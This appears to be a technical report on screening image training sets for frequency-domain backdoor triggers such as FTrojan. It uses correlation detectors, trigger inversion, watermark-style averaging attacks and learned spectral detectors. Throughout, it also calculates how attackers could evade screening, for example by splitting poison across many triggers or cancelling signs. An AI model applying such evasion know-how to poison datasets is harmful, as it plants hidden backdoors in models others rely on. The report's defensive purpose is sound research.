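With an assumed $\sigma$ of 10, the sum has a standard deviation of 20 and the trigger shifts it by 120, which gives an index of 6. A false-alarm rate of one in a million requires a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations, or 95. The detector misses a poisoned image only if the image's own content lowers the sum by more than 25. This happens about 11% of the time, so the detector catches about 89% of poisoned images.

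The table repeats the calculation for other assumed values of $\sigma$. The last column replaces the normal distribution with the heavier-tailed Laplacian and raises the threshold to 6.5 standard deviations, which keeps the false-alarm rate at one in a million.

| Assumed $\sigma$ | Detectability index | Detection rate, normal | Detection rate, Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
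| 7.5 | 8 | 99.9% | 93% |
| 10 | 6 | 89% | 28% |
| 15 | 4 | 23% | 1% |
| 20 | 3 | 4% | 0.1% |

A detection rate of 89% may be enough to stop the attack. If 50 of 50,000 images are poisoned, the detector misses about five, or 0.01% of the set. That is the lowest poisoning rate Wang and colleagues tried, and they reported high attack success only at rates of about 0.1% or higher.

The detector performs this well only because it is given the trigger's pattern. Generic outlier tests failed against FTrojan, and a calculation suggests why. Suppose a screener divides each of an image's 3,072 coefficients by its standard deviation and adds up the squares. In clean images with independent normal coefficients, the total averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of 78. At $\sigma=10$, the trigger adds only 36 to the total, less than half a standard deviation.

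### How much the coefficients vary in real images

The table shows that the result depends heavily on $\sigma$. *Is There a Better Source Distribution than Gaussian?* (2025), a paper on image generation, measured the spread of DCT coefficients in 8×8 blocks of CIFAR-10. Some coefficients in the colour channels had standard deviations below 2, or even below 1.4, but none in the brightness channel did. (These figures make sense only for pixel values from 0 to 255. On a scale of 0 to 1, most brightness coefficients would have qualified too.)

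The measurement used smaller blocks than FTrojan, but with energy-preserving weights the spread depends mainly on the wave's spacing and much less on block size. FTrojan's wave at (31, 31) is close to the highest frequency in an 8×8 block, where the spread is probably smallest. Its wave at (15, 15) is nearer the middle of the range and should vary more. *Everything at Every Scale* (2026) reports that the variance of CIFAR-10's DCT coefficients falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency, though less regularly at the highest frequencies. If the colour channels follow the same rule, $\sigma$ at (15, 15) is about twice its value at (31, 31).

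With σ values of 4 and 2, the index is 19 for the simple sum and 24 for a matched filter. The assumed $\sigma$ of 10 therefore looks cautious for CIFAR-10, although the U and V channels are scaled slightly differently from those in the measurement. A screener with clean images can measure all four values directly.

The normal model may also fit better here than it does for the photographs in watermark experiments. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) assume that an image's statistics are the same everywhere. In theory, under this assumption, each DFT coefficient approaches a normal distribution as the image grows, and any two coefficients at different frequencies become independent. They plotted coefficients from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and found that most were close to normal. The squares of 32 randomly chosen coefficients were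 also nearly uncorrelated.

Hernández, Amado and Pérez-González found much heavier tails, but in 8×8 blocks of larger photographs. A block is often smooth or crossed by an edge, whereas a coefficient of a whole image averages over many such areas. Even so, 50,000 images are too few to confirm a threshold that only one clean image in a million should exceed. The Laplacian column is a useful warning if $\sigma$ is near 10, but matters little if $\sigma$ is 5 or less.

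### Correlation between the colour channels

The independence that Torralba and Weiss found is between frequencies. FTrojan uses each frequency twice, once in U and once in V, and these two coefficients may well be correlated. If their correlation is $\rho$, the index becomes

$$d=\frac{A\sqrt m}{\sigma\sqrt{1+\rho}}$$

A positive correlation between the channels makes the trigger harder to detect, because the trigger raises the coefficients in both channels together and clean images then often do the same. A matched filter does not help when the variances are equal, because it gives the four coefficients the same weights as the simple sum.

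*Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) gives an idea of the size of such correlations. It takes the differences in fine noise between pairs of the red, green and blue channels, then correlates those differences. The correlations ranged from 0.1 to about 0.45 in uncompressed images, and from 0.3 to about 0.65 after compression with JPEG AI, which uses neural networks. If the same values applied to U and V, with $\sigma=10$, a correlation of 0.1 would lower the detection rate from 89% to 83%, 0.45 would lower it to 59%, and 0.65 to 47%.

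But U and V are different mixtures of the three colours, so even the sign of their correlation could be different. Blue raises U and lowers V, while orange does the opposite, so pictures with a lot of blue and orange could have a negative correlation, which helps the screener. At a correlation of −0.45, the index rises to 8.1 and the detector misses almost nothing.

### When the template does not fit

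The pattern that a screener gives the detector is called a template. A small error in the template can ruin the result, because different DCT waves are exactly uncorrelated. The next table shows several errors for a 32×32 image with $\sigma=10$, using the same threshold as before. The shifts wrap around the edges of the image.

| Mismatch | Correlation with the trigger | Detectability index | Detection rate |
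|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | 89% |
| One of the two waves at a neighbouring frequency | 0.5 | 3 | 4% |
| Both waves at neighbouring frequencies | 0 | 0 | 1 in a million |
| Image mirrored left to right | −1 | −6 | almost zero |
| Image shifted one pixel sideways | −0.48 | −2.9 | almost zero |
| Image shifted one pixel sideways and one down | 0.50 | 3 | 4% |

Mirroring reverses the sign of every DCT wave with an odd number of half-cycles across the image. Both of FTrojan's waves have an odd number, so in a mirrored image the trigger lowers the score by as much as it would otherwise raise it. Testing for large scores of either sign fixes this. The test needs a threshold of 4.89 to keep the same false-alarm rate, and it catches 87% of poisoned images, mirrored or not.

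Detection has more margin for error on larger photographs. On 224×224 images, Wang and colleagues used a strength of 50 in 196 coefficients, so with $\sigma=10$ and independent blocks the index would be 70. If someone crops the image after poisoning, the 32-pixel block grid no longer lines up with the detector's. A shift of one pixel both horizontally and vertically halves the index to 35, which is still far above any reasonable threshold. The screener can also test all 1,024 possible grid positions, which raises the threshold only to about 6.

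Resizing is worse because the error builds up across the picture. Enlarging a photograph by 10% stretches each 32-pixel block to about 35 pixels, so by the start of the seventh block the pattern is about 19 pixels out of place. Resizing also changes the wave's frequency. A screener can resize the template to match, but has to try several scales if the correct one is unknown.

Using the wrong embedding rule is a more basic mistake. A template for FTrojan has almost nothing in common with FIBA's blended magnitudes, which are at low frequencies (*A Dual Stealthy Backdoor*, 2023). A fixed wave would miss a blend even at the right frequencies, because the added signal varies in phase. A detector for magnitudes would need the attacker's source picture. At the index of about 3 calculated for a 15% blend, it would catch only 4% of poisoned images with a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

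Li and colleagues tested how well a learned template transfers between triggers. They trained a linear detector on the logarithms of Fourier magnitudes, using images with an 8×8 checkerboard trigger. The detector worked less well on a 2×2 checkerboard and was close to chance on the version of FTrojan that they had revived after compression. A detector trained on the revived FTrojan itself had a balanced accuracy of 58.7%, where guessing gives 50%. These results may not apply to a correlation detector used against the original FTrojan, because that detector uses the sign of the change, which magnitudes discard, and because reviving the trigger had made it vary between images.

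### A library of published triggers

The simplest source of templates is a collection of known attacks. Wang and colleagues published their code, and an attacker who ran it with the default settings would use exactly the frequencies in the worked example. Testing 1,000 stored patterns takes little compute and, under the normal model, raises the threshold only to 6.00.

However, an attacker can change the settings, and FTrojan also works at many other frequencies. To cover this family of triggers, the library could include every pair of frequencies. A 32×32 channel has 523,776 pairs, and testing all of them raises the threshold to 6.94. With an index of 6, the detector would catch 17% of poisoned images. With an index of 12, it would catch nearly all of them, or about 61% if the coefficients are Laplacian.

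Exhaustive testing becomes impractical once the attacker alters more frequencies or varies their strengths. Hammoud and Ghanem chose frequencies based on the attacked model's sensitivity, so no one could list their trigger in advance. *FreqDoor* mentions sinusoidal signals, low-frequency perturbations and adaptive frequency triggers among earlier designs. A library can hold only those with a fixed pattern.

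Existing collections of attacks would not fill such a library either, because they are meant to test defences. Abad and colleagues found that most evaluations of defences use simple, visible patches and rarely consider imperceptible triggers. The ten attacks that Tajalli and colleagues compared in October 2026 include patches, blended pictures, image warping and colour quantisation, but no simple spectral trigger like FTrojan. A library is worth having because it takes so little effort and would catch a careless attacker, but a clean result is almost no evidence that a careful attacker has not tampered with the images.

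### Reconstructing the trigger from a trained model

Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that makes a trained model assign images to a particular class. A screener who has not trained a model could train a temporary one on the suspect data, reconstruct the trigger, use it as a template to remove poisoned images, and then train again.

Neural Cleanse, a well-known inversion method, searches for a small pattern for each class that makes the model predict that class whatever the image. It flags the model if one class needs an unusually small pattern, indicated by an anomaly index above 2. When Wang and colleagues ran it on models with FTrojan's backdoor, it flagged neither the CIFAR-10 model nor the traffic-sign model. Their indexes were 1.85 and 1.62, compared with 1.25 and 1.33 for clean models. Another method, ABS, which reconstructs triggers from suspicious neurons, also failed to distinguish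 the backdoored CIFAR-10 model from a clean one.

Wang and colleagues attribute Neural Cleanse's failure to their trigger covering the whole image. A search that counted altered DCT coefficients instead of altered pixels might do better, because FTrojan changes only four coefficients.

The reconstructed patterns may still be useful as templates even if the anomaly index does not flag the model. The screener could ignore the index and test all ten patterns, one for each class, which would raise the threshold to 5.20 standard deviations. If one pattern matched the true trigger exactly, the detector in the worked example would still catch 79% of poisoned images. If the best pattern had a correlation of only 0.5 with the trigger, the detector would catch about 1%.

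According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), inversion methods often identify the right class but produce a pattern that barely resembles the original trigger. Researchers paid less attention to this because an inaccurate pattern can still help to repair a model. Once the target class is known, even using random images in place of the trigger can bring the attack success rate below 30%. A correlation detector depends much more on an accurate pattern. If the attacker has hidden the trigger among natural features, inversion may recover those features instead, and the detector would then flag clean images that contain them.

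Recent evidence on invisible triggers is mixed. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US research programme for detecting backdoored models, found that inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the test rounds, but this task doesn't require an accurate copy of the trigger. The report also warns that inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger and can struggle when several triggers share a target class. *Isolate Trigger* likewise describes full-image triggers as significantly harder to detect.

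*InverTune* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It reconstructs triggers in models similar to CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions, and usually needs only a few hundred steps. Its developers say it can handle spatially distributed triggers and even global transformations, which suggests that invisible spectral triggers can in principle be reconstructed. But no published test appears to show how well a reconstructed spectral trigger works as a template for a correlation detector.

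### One poisoned image caught by other means

A screener might find a poisoned image through a manual label check or a suspicious mistake by an earlier model. If the screener can also find the original, perhaps because the attacker took it from a public dataset, subtracting it from the poisoned image gives the trigger almost exactly. For a fixed trigger, this is the best source of a template. If the two files have different compression histories, the difference will also contain compression errors.

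A single triggered image is much less useful without its clean original, because a template made from the whole image would mostly match the image's ordinary content. In the worked example, once all the coefficients are rescaled to equal variance, the template's correlation with the trigger would be about 0.11, which would cut the index from 6 to 0.65.

The screener could instead look for unusually large coefficients in the captured image. With $\sigma=10$, the trigger moves four of them by three standard deviations, but if the coefficients are normally distributed, about eight of the 3,072 in a clean image are also that far from the mean. With $\sigma=5$, the shift is six standard deviations, so the four should stand out clearly. But if the coefficients are Laplacian, two or three clean ones will typically be more than five standard deviations from the mean.

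The trigger may also be stronger in an image caught while the model is in use than in the training images. Tajalli and colleagues found this difference in three of their ten attacks: two designed to evade detection and a clean-label attack called Narcissus. The template would still work if only the strength differed. But if the trigger were half as strong in the training images, the index in the worked example would fall from 6 to 3, and the detection rate from 89% to 4%.

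## Recovering an unknown trigger from many images

A single poisoned image makes a poor template because its ordinary content is much stronger than the trigger. Averaging many poisoned images cancels most of that content, which varies from image to image, but keeps a fixed trigger. Watermark researchers know this as an attack in which someone who collects enough images marked with the same secret carrier can estimate the carrier, then remove or forge the mark. A screener without a template also has to estimate an unknown signal shared by many images.

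### How many images give away a carrier

Cayre, Fontaine and Furon (2005), in *Watermarking Security Part One*, borrow their approach from code-breaking. They assume the attacker knows the watermarking method but not the secret key, which in spread-spectrum schemes means the carriers. Each marked image leaks a little information about the key, and a scheme's security level is the number of images the attacker needs to estimate the key accurately. Pérez-Freire and Perez-González (2009), in *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking Security*, use "security" in much the same way. Security differs from robustness, which is a mark's ability to survive compression and other processing, and a very robust mark can still be easy to estimate.

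Cayre and colleagues considered three kinds of attacker. In a watermarked-only attack, the attacker has only marked images. In a known-message attack, they also know the message hidden in each image, and in a known-original attack they have the unmarked originals. A screener is closest to the watermarked-only attacker.

The simplest case is a watermark that adds the same signal $w$ to every image, as a fixed trigger does. If the clean coefficients are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the attacker can estimate each $w_i$ by averaging that coefficient over $n$ marked images:

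$$\hat w_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}y_{ij},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat w_i)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Cayre and colleagues measured the leak with Fisher information, whose inverse is the lowest variance that any unbiased estimate can have. Here that limit is also $\sigma^2/n$, so nothing beats plain averaging. (Their formula for this case has an extra factor of 1/4 because of a slip in differentiating a square. Their later formulas for spread-spectrum marks do not have it.)

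For a single carrier with total energy $\gamma^2$, they put the security level at $\sigma^2/\gamma^2$. When all coefficients have the same variance, this equals $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the detectability index, so a mark that is easier for its owner to detect is also easier for an outsider to estimate.

The number of images also depends on how many coefficients the attacker has to estimate. With $N$ coefficients, the average contains the carrier's energy $\gamma^2$ plus noise energy of $N\sigma^2/n$, so its correlation with the true carrier is about

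$$\rho=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+N/(n\,d^2)}}$$

In the FTrojan example with $\sigma=10$, $d$ is 6 and $N$ is 3,072. Averaging 28 poisoned images gives a correlation of 0.5 with the trigger, and averaging 364 gives 0.9. A screener who expects only a few altered coefficients needs far fewer images. In an average of ten, the four altered coefficients are 9.5 standard errors above zero, while the other 3,068 seldom reach 4.5.

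### Carriers that change sign

Most watermarks also carry a message, which makes averaging less useful. If a bit of 1 adds the carrier and a bit of 0 subtracts it, averaging many images with different messages cancels the carrier out. Attackers can instead use blind source separation, which recovers several signals from mixtures of them, such as the voices of several speakers from several microphones. It requires the signals to be independent and allows at most one of them to be normally distributed. Message bits are far from normally distributed because they take only two values.

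The method recovers the carriers but not their order or signs. Cayre and colleagues were surprised to find that an attacker who doesn't know the messages has almost no other disadvantage. With $N_c$ carriers, they put the security level at about $N_c\,\sigma^2/\gamma^2$ whether or not the attacker knows the messages. *Watermarking security part two* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, 2005) examines the computing effort and checks the theoretical levels in simulations.

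Not knowing the recovered pattern's sign would stop an attacker from reading messages, but a screener can easily test for both signs. Blind source separation could also help with sets that contain several repeated patterns, such as a trigger, Adobe's dither and an image generator's own pattern. The method could in principle separate them because each pattern's presence in an image is again a two-valued quantity, but it would not identify which one is the trigger.

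Cayre and colleagues also analysed a scheme that replaces selected bits of an image's features with message bits. If the messages are random, an attacker cannot learn which positions the scheme uses, however many marked images they collect. If the message is always the same, the attacker can soon identify those positions because their bits never change. With 64 secret positions among 512, about one of the other 448 will also stay constant across ten images by chance, but almost certainly none will across 20. A trigger that replaces DCT or DFT coefficients with fixed target values is similar to the constant-message case.

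### Recovering a subspace with principal components

Doerr and Dugelay's *Danger of Low-Dimensional Watermarking Subspaces* uses a different method for marks that vary from image to image. Many schemes build every mark from the same few secret patterns, so all the marks lie in a small subspace of the possible images. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a collection of vectors varies most, and an attacker can use it to find this subspace without identifying the individual patterns.

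Doerr and Dugelay blurred each marked image slightly and subtracted the result from the image, which left the fine detail where watermarks usually are. They discarded values above 8 grey levels because these mostly came from edges. They then estimated the subspace by applying principal component analysis to what remained. Removing everything in that subspace from an image removed most of its mark.

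The test used 500 images of 512×512 pixels with a PSNR of about 38 dB. Even with 60 secret patterns, each changing a typical pixel by only about 0.4 grey levels, the attack removed at least 63% of the watermark's energy. Adjusting the mark's strength to the local texture, which designers do to hide it better, made the attack only slightly less effective.

A screener would need a step like the blurring, because otherwise the strongest components would reflect broad shading in the pictures. Rescaling the DCT coefficients to equal variance reduces the influence of that shading more thoroughly. But linear rescaling doesn't remove heavy tails, so discarding extreme values would still help.

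### What averaging reveals in twelve watermarks

In *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?*, Yang, Ci and colleagues tested the simplest form of the attack on twelve image watermarks, many based on neural networks. They averaged the marked images, subtracted the average of clean images, and treated the difference as the watermark. They tried this both with the originals of the marked images as the clean set and with unrelated photographs, which are closer to what a screener would have. An earlier version of the study, *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (Yang, Ci and colleagues, 2024), describes the patterns in more detail.

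The table shows what the averages revealed for ten of the methods and how well each watermark's own detector worked after Yang and colleagues subtracted the pattern from marked images. A score of 1 is perfect detection, and 0.5 is chance.

| Watermark | Pattern in the average | Detector's score after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | Ripples spreading from the corners | 0.24 |
| RoSteALS | Grid of patches | 0.24 |
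| Gaussian Shading | Strong fixed pattern | 0.56 |
| DwtDctSvd | Vertical lines like a barcode | 0.57 |
| RAWatermark | Noise-like bias | 0.57 |
| Stable Signature | Repeating grid | above 0.95 |
| RivaGAN | Greenish tint | above 0.95 |
| SSL | Noise-like bias | above 0.95 |
| DwtDct | Very slight bias | above 0.95 |
| HiDDeN | Nothing | above 0.95 |

Of the other two, RingID left concentric rings with bright spots in the centre, and WmAdapter's detector stayed above 0.95. The first five methods and RingID add much the same pattern to every image, while the rest adapt the pattern to the image.

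Averaging worked even on Tree-Ring, which puts a ring in the Fourier transform of the random noise from which an image generator starts, rather than in the finished image. The average of the generated images contained ripples whose Fourier transform was almost identical to the original ring. When Yang and colleagues added these ripples to clean images, the detector accepted the forgeries, so the estimate was good enough to imitate the watermark as well as damage it.

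A low score after subtraction doesn't always mean that the attacker recovered the pattern accurately. With five unrelated images, RAWatermark's score fell to 0.13, but the PSNR was 17.9 dB because the estimate still contained a lot of picture content. With 5,000 images, the score was 0.57 and the PSNR was 28.0 dB. In general, Yang and colleagues needed more than 50 images with their originals, or more than 100 without them, to avoid visible damage.

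Screening is easier than removal in that it needs only a constant trace that clean images lack. Stable Signature's repeating grid could serve as such a trace, even though it was not enough to disable the detector. HiDDeN left no such trace, even when the originals were available. Because the DCT and DFT are linear, a pattern that averages to zero in the pixels also averages to zero in every coefficient, so neither average would reveal a trigger that behaved like HiDDeN.

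### When only some of the images are marked

All of these attackers know that every image they collect is marked. A screener has a set of images that are probably mostly clean, and does not know which ones are poisoned or whether any are.

If a share $\varepsilon$ of the images contains the trigger, their average contains the trigger at $\varepsilon$ times its full strength, with about the same noise. Estimating the trigger equally accurately therefore takes $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as many images as when all of them contain it. This factor is 9 when one-third of a class is poisoned and 62,500 when 0.4% is.

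Clean images weaken the recovered pattern without changing its shape, but images with other marks also change the shape. When Yang and colleagues mixed images carrying three different Tree-Ring patterns, the detector's score after subtraction rose from below 0.2 to above 0.7. If the three patterns are equally strong and uncorrelated, their average has a correlation of only 0.58 with each one.

Class labels help the screener because they concentrate the trigger. In both dirty-label and clean-label poisoning, the poisoned images all have the target label, so the screener can average each class separately. Suppose that the target class has $n$ images, that one coefficient has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in clean images, and that the trigger raises it by $A$. The class average is then $\mu+\varepsilon A$, with a standard error of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and the shift in standard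 errors is

$$z=\frac{\varepsilon A\sqrt n}{\sigma}$$

An attacker who poisons 5% of CIFAR-10 alters 2,500 images. If they come equally from all ten classes, 250 are already in the target class and 2,250 move into it, so the class grows to 7,250 images, 34.5% of them poisoned. With FTrojan's $A$ of 30 and $\sigma=10$, the class average shifts by 10.3 with a standard error of 0.117, which gives a $z$ of 88.

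The screener may get a somewhat lower figure in practice. The mixture of clean and poisoned images makes the class more variable, so a screener who estimates $\sigma$ from the suspect class will get a $z$ of about 51. One who knows $\sigma$ but has to estimate $\mu$ from 10,000 trusted images will get 67. All of these are overwhelming. (In CIFAR-10 the class sizes alone would reveal this attack, since each class should have 5,000 images, but a collection from the web has no such standard.)

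The next table gives $z$ for a single FTrojan coefficient at lower poisoning rates. The two smaller values of $\sigma$ are estimates for the trigger's two waves, based on published measurements.

| Poisoned images | Images in the target class | $z$ if $\sigma=10$ | $z$ if $\sigma=4$ | $z$ if $\sigma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7,250 | 88 | 220 | 440 |
| 500 | 5,450 | 20 | 51 | 102 |
| 50 | 5,045 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
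| 20 | 5,018 | 0.85 | 2.1 | 4.2 |

If $\sigma$ is 10, twenty poisoned images shift the average by less than one standard error, which is too little to distinguish from chance. But a screener who knew the pattern would catch about 18 of those 20 with a false-alarm rate of one in a million. Averaging works well only when a large part of the class carries the trigger. Clean-label attacks should be good targets for it, since the ones on handwritten digits needed to poison 20% to 40% of a class.

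### Searching thousands of coefficients

A screener who doesn't know which coefficients the attacker altered has to test all 3,072 in each of the ten classes. To keep the chance of any false alarm in these 30,720 tests at 1%, the screener has to raise the threshold from 2.6 standard errors to 5.1. In a class of 5,000 images, this gives an even chance of detecting the trigger when about 120 images are poisoned if $\sigma=10$, or about 24 if $\sigma=2$.

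Adding the two colour channels can lower these numbers. FTrojan raises the same frequency in both channels, so if the channels vary independently, their sum has a $z$ 1.41 times as high. For 20 poisoned images at $\sigma=2$, this raises $z$ from 4.2 to 6.0. The number of tests also falls to 10,240 and the threshold to 4.9, so the screener would probably find the trigger.

A trigger that spreads its energy over all the coefficients may not shift any one of them enough to be detected. The screener can then measure each shift in standard errors, square it, and add up the squares. For a spread trigger with the same detectability index of 6, about 230 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 would raise this total by five standard deviations. That is about twice as many images as for FTrojan, but less than 5% of the class.

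Principal component analysis also works on mixtures and doesn't need labels. After rescaling to equal variance, the trigger adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ to the variance along its own direction. That direction becomes recoverable when the added variance exceeds roughly $\sqrt{N/n}$, by a standard result on random matrices. For FTrojan at 5% of the whole training set, with $d=6$, the added variance is 1.71 and the threshold is 0.25. At 0.1%, the added variance is 0.04, which is below the threshold. The *Spectral Signatures* defence applies related mathematics to a trained network's internal representations instead of to the image.

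### Why signed coefficients are easier to pool than magnitudes

The class-average test needs a good value for $\mu$, the average in clean images. For most DCT coefficients, $\mu$ is close to zero because positive and negative values nearly cancel over thousands of pictures. A coefficient's sign depends on where light and dark areas fall relative to its cosine wave, and moving the object slightly can reverse it. Some low frequencies are exceptions. For example, outdoor photographs tend to be brighter at the top, so the coefficient for a gradual change from top to bottom does not average zero.

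Magnitudes cannot cancel when averaged over images because they are never negative. If the real and imaginary parts of a DFT coefficient are independent zero-mean normals with equal variance, the mean magnitude is 1.9 times the magnitude's standard deviation. Classes with more texture also have larger magnitudes. If a clean class of 5,000 images has magnitudes 10% higher than the reference, its average is 13.5 standard errors above the reference.

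This makes averages much less useful against triggers that blend magnitudes. The 15% blend in the earlier example raised a magnitude by 0.15 standard deviations. With 34.5% of 7,250 images poisoned, $z$ is 4.4, and ordinary differences between classes could produce a much larger value. The screener would have to look for a pattern across frequencies that texture does not explain.

The variance of a coefficient has the same problem. An attacker could add the trigger to half of the poisoned images and subtract it from the other half, if the network can learn both versions. This would leave the class average unchanged but raise the variance by $\varepsilon A^2$. In the example with 2,500 poisoned images, the variance would rise by 310%, which ordinary differences in texture are unlikely to explain. With 20 poisoned images, it would rise by 3.6%, which ordinary differences could easily hide.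 A mixture of mirrored and unmirrored images would also cancel FTrojan's shift, because mirroring reverses the sign of both its waves.

Even for signed coefficients, pooling is so sensitive that random variation may not be the main cause of false alarms. With $\sigma=10$ and 5,000 images, a shift of 0.72 in one coefficient reaches the threshold of 5.1. In a 32×32 image, that shift is a wave with an amplitude of less than 0.05 grey levels. Dither, JPEG rounding or a resizing program could easily leave an average pattern of that size. Comparing each class with the others, instead of with zero, removes any bias that all classes share, but it does not help if one class came from a different source. Raising the threshold would exclude some harmless patterns but would also miss rare triggers.

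### From a class average to a template

If the test finds a trigger, it also gives the screener an estimate of the trigger's pattern, which the detectors in the previous section lacked. With 2,500 poisoned images and $\sigma=10$, the difference between the target class's average and the clean average has a correlation of 0.95 with FTrojan's pattern. Keeping only the coefficients above the threshold leaves the four that FTrojan altered, each estimated to within about 1%.

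The average gives only the product $\varepsilon A$, not the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ and the trigger's strength $A$ separately. The screener can find both by also using the rise in variance, which is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)A^2$ for a trigger that always has the same sign. In this example the average rises by 10.3 and the variance by 203. Dividing 203 by 10.3 gives $(1-\varepsilon)A=19.7$, and adding 10.3 gives $A=30$, so the poisoned share is about a third.

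The screener can then use the pattern as a template to test individual images. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the detector would miss 11% of the poisoned images, or about 275, which could still be enough to plant the backdoor. But the screener now knows the target class and can accept more false alarms there. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the screener would discard about 48 of the 4,750 clean images in the class and probably miss none of the poisoned ones.

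### Why outlier tests missed the same trigger

Wang and colleagues tested FTrojan with three general outlier detection methods. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen coefficients, and flags images that it can separate from the rest in a few splits. A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild its inputs, and images that it rebuilds badly count as outliers. COPOD estimates how far out in its distribution each coefficient lies and combines the results.

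Wang and colleagues transformed the images to the frequency domain, normalised the coefficients and ranked the images from most to least unusual. When 5% of the training set was poisoned, between 5% and 6% of the images at the top of the rankings were poisoned, compared with the 5% expected from a random ranking.

This is consistent with a $z$ of 88 because one test examines images individually and the other examines their average. In a single image with $\sigma=10$, the trigger's four shifts of three standard deviations do not stand out from the picture's own large coefficients. Averaging 7,250 images reduces the noise by a factor of 85 but the shift by a factor of only 2.9, so the shift grows from 3 standard deviations to 88 standard errors.

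All three outlier methods are also poorly suited to this trigger because they look for images that differ from the rest, and 2,500 images with the same shift resemble one another. An isolation forest typically uses eight splits to reach an image, so the chance that any of them involves one of the four altered coefficients is about 1%. Wang and colleagues also ranked the images without their labels, so the methods could not use the fact that the shifted images were all in one class.

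Their results don't show that $\sigma$ is large, either. With the smaller $\sigma$ values of 4 and 2, FTrojan would add about 560 to the sum of an image's squared, rescaled coefficients, compared with 36 when $\sigma$ is 10. But photographs differ in contrast, and if contrast varies by 25% from image to image, this sum varies by about 1,500, which hides either amount. So a test that combines all the coefficients of one image mostly finds high-contrast pictures.

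Wang and colleagues did not compare class averages, so the figure of 88 is still only a calculation. Checking it would be easy because the test needs only the average DCT of each class.

### Watermarks built to resist estimation

Watermark designers have several defenses against carrier estimation that a trigger designer could try to copy. The simplest is to use more than one carrier, which Yang and colleagues recommend only as a partial remedy. If an attacker divided the 2,500 poisoned images among ten triggers at different frequencies, each would have a $z$ of 8.8 at $\sigma=10$, and the screener would still find them all. With 20 triggers, $z$ would fall to 4.4, below the threshold of 5.1. Each trigger would then be in only 125 images, or 0.25% of the training set, but FTrojan has worked at lower rates.

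Doerr and Dugelay suggest making the mark depend on the image. In one version, the embedder uses a secret key to compute a signature from the image, then changes the carrier according to that signature. The owner's detector can compute the same signature and undo the change. To anyone without the key, the marks appear scattered over all possible directions.

A backdoor cannot copy this design as easily, because the classifier has no key. It has to learn the connection between picture and trigger from the poisoned images, which the screener also has. A simple connection might be learnable, but a random-looking one would probably give the classifier nothing to generalise from.

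*Natural Watermarking* makes it impossible to estimate the carriers from marked images alone if the host is normally distributed. Ordinary spread-spectrum embedding shifts an image's correlation with each carrier up or down, which leaves an unusual distribution that blind source separation can find. Natural watermarking keeps the size of the correlation and sets its sign according to the message bit. Over many images with random messages, the correlations therefore have the same normal distribution as before embedding.

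The messages must be random to hide the trigger from averaging. If every poisoned image carried the same message, the correlation with each carrier would be positive in all of them, and its average over those images would rise from zero to 0.8 standard deviations. With 34.5% of 7,250 images poisoned, the average over the whole set would shift by 23 standard errors along each carrier. Even a single carrier spread over all 3,072 coefficients would raise the sum of their squared shifts by seven standard deviations, enough to reveal the trigger.

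To avoid being found by averaging, a trigger would have to vary in every coefficient and keep only a relationship between coefficients constant. For example, it could make two correlations always match in sign, while the sign they share varies between images. The phase-shift trigger works somewhat like this, so no average of single coefficients can find it.

However, the distribution of triggered images must differ from that of clean ones, or the classifier could not tell them apart and the backdoor would not work. To find the difference, the screener has to test the right combination of coefficients. Testing all 4.7 million pairs in a small colour image, in each of ten classes, raises the threshold only from 5.1 to about 6.4 standard errors. If the trigger gave one pair a correlation of 0.5 that clean images lack, then in a class with 34.5% of its 7,250 images poisoned, the pair would stand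 out by about 15 standard errors. Testing all 4.8 billion combinations of three coefficients raises the threshold only to about 7.3 standard errors, but takes a thousand times as much computing.

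## Detectors that learn from spectra or consult a trained model

Testing every combination of coefficients soon takes too much computing, but a neural network can learn useful combinations from examples. Some researchers have trained networks to recognise altered spectra. Others train a classifier on the suspect data, let it learn any backdoor, and then look for images that produce unusual responses. Neither approach needs the trigger's pattern, but a screener usually has to measure the false-alarm rate instead of calculating it.

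### A network trained on altered spectra

Zeng and colleagues wanted a detector that would work without any knowledge of the trigger, so they used substitute triggers for training. They altered copies of clean images by pasting in a white or coloured rectangle, adding random noise, drawing a shadow, or mixing in a faint copy of another image. They then trained a network to distinguish the DCT spectra of the clean images from those of the altered ones. For CIFAR-10, the training set contained 100,000 spectra, half of them clean.

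The five alterations imitate common ways of inserting a trigger. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so clean images have little energy at high frequencies. A pattern pasted in or added on top disrupts this similarity and adds high-frequency energy. None of the triggers in the tests appeared in the training set.

A linear detector is a correlation detector whose template comes from training examples. It was enough for face photographs of 224×224 pixels, where it caught 97% to 100% of the triggered images. On CIFAR-10, a linear detector caught only 28% of images with a white-square trigger, with about 21% false alarms. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of high-frequency coefficients in a large image. For small images, they used a network with six convolutional layers.

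Over 20 combinations of trigger and dataset, the average detection rate was 98.5%. The paper reports accuracy instead of false-alarm rates, but half of each test set was clean, so the false-alarm rate follows from the other two figures. If $A$ is the accuracy, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, all in per cent, then

$$A=\tfrac12D+\tfrac12(100-F),\qquad\text{so}\qquad F=100+D-2A$$

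The table applies this to the white-square trigger. GTSRB contains German traffic signs and TSRD Chinese ones.

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 94.10% | 90.50% | 2.3% |
| GTSRB | GTSRB | 90.23% | 92.55% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 68.23% | 99.61% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, tuned on 100 GTSRB images | GTSRB | 89.44% | 95.95% | 17.1% |
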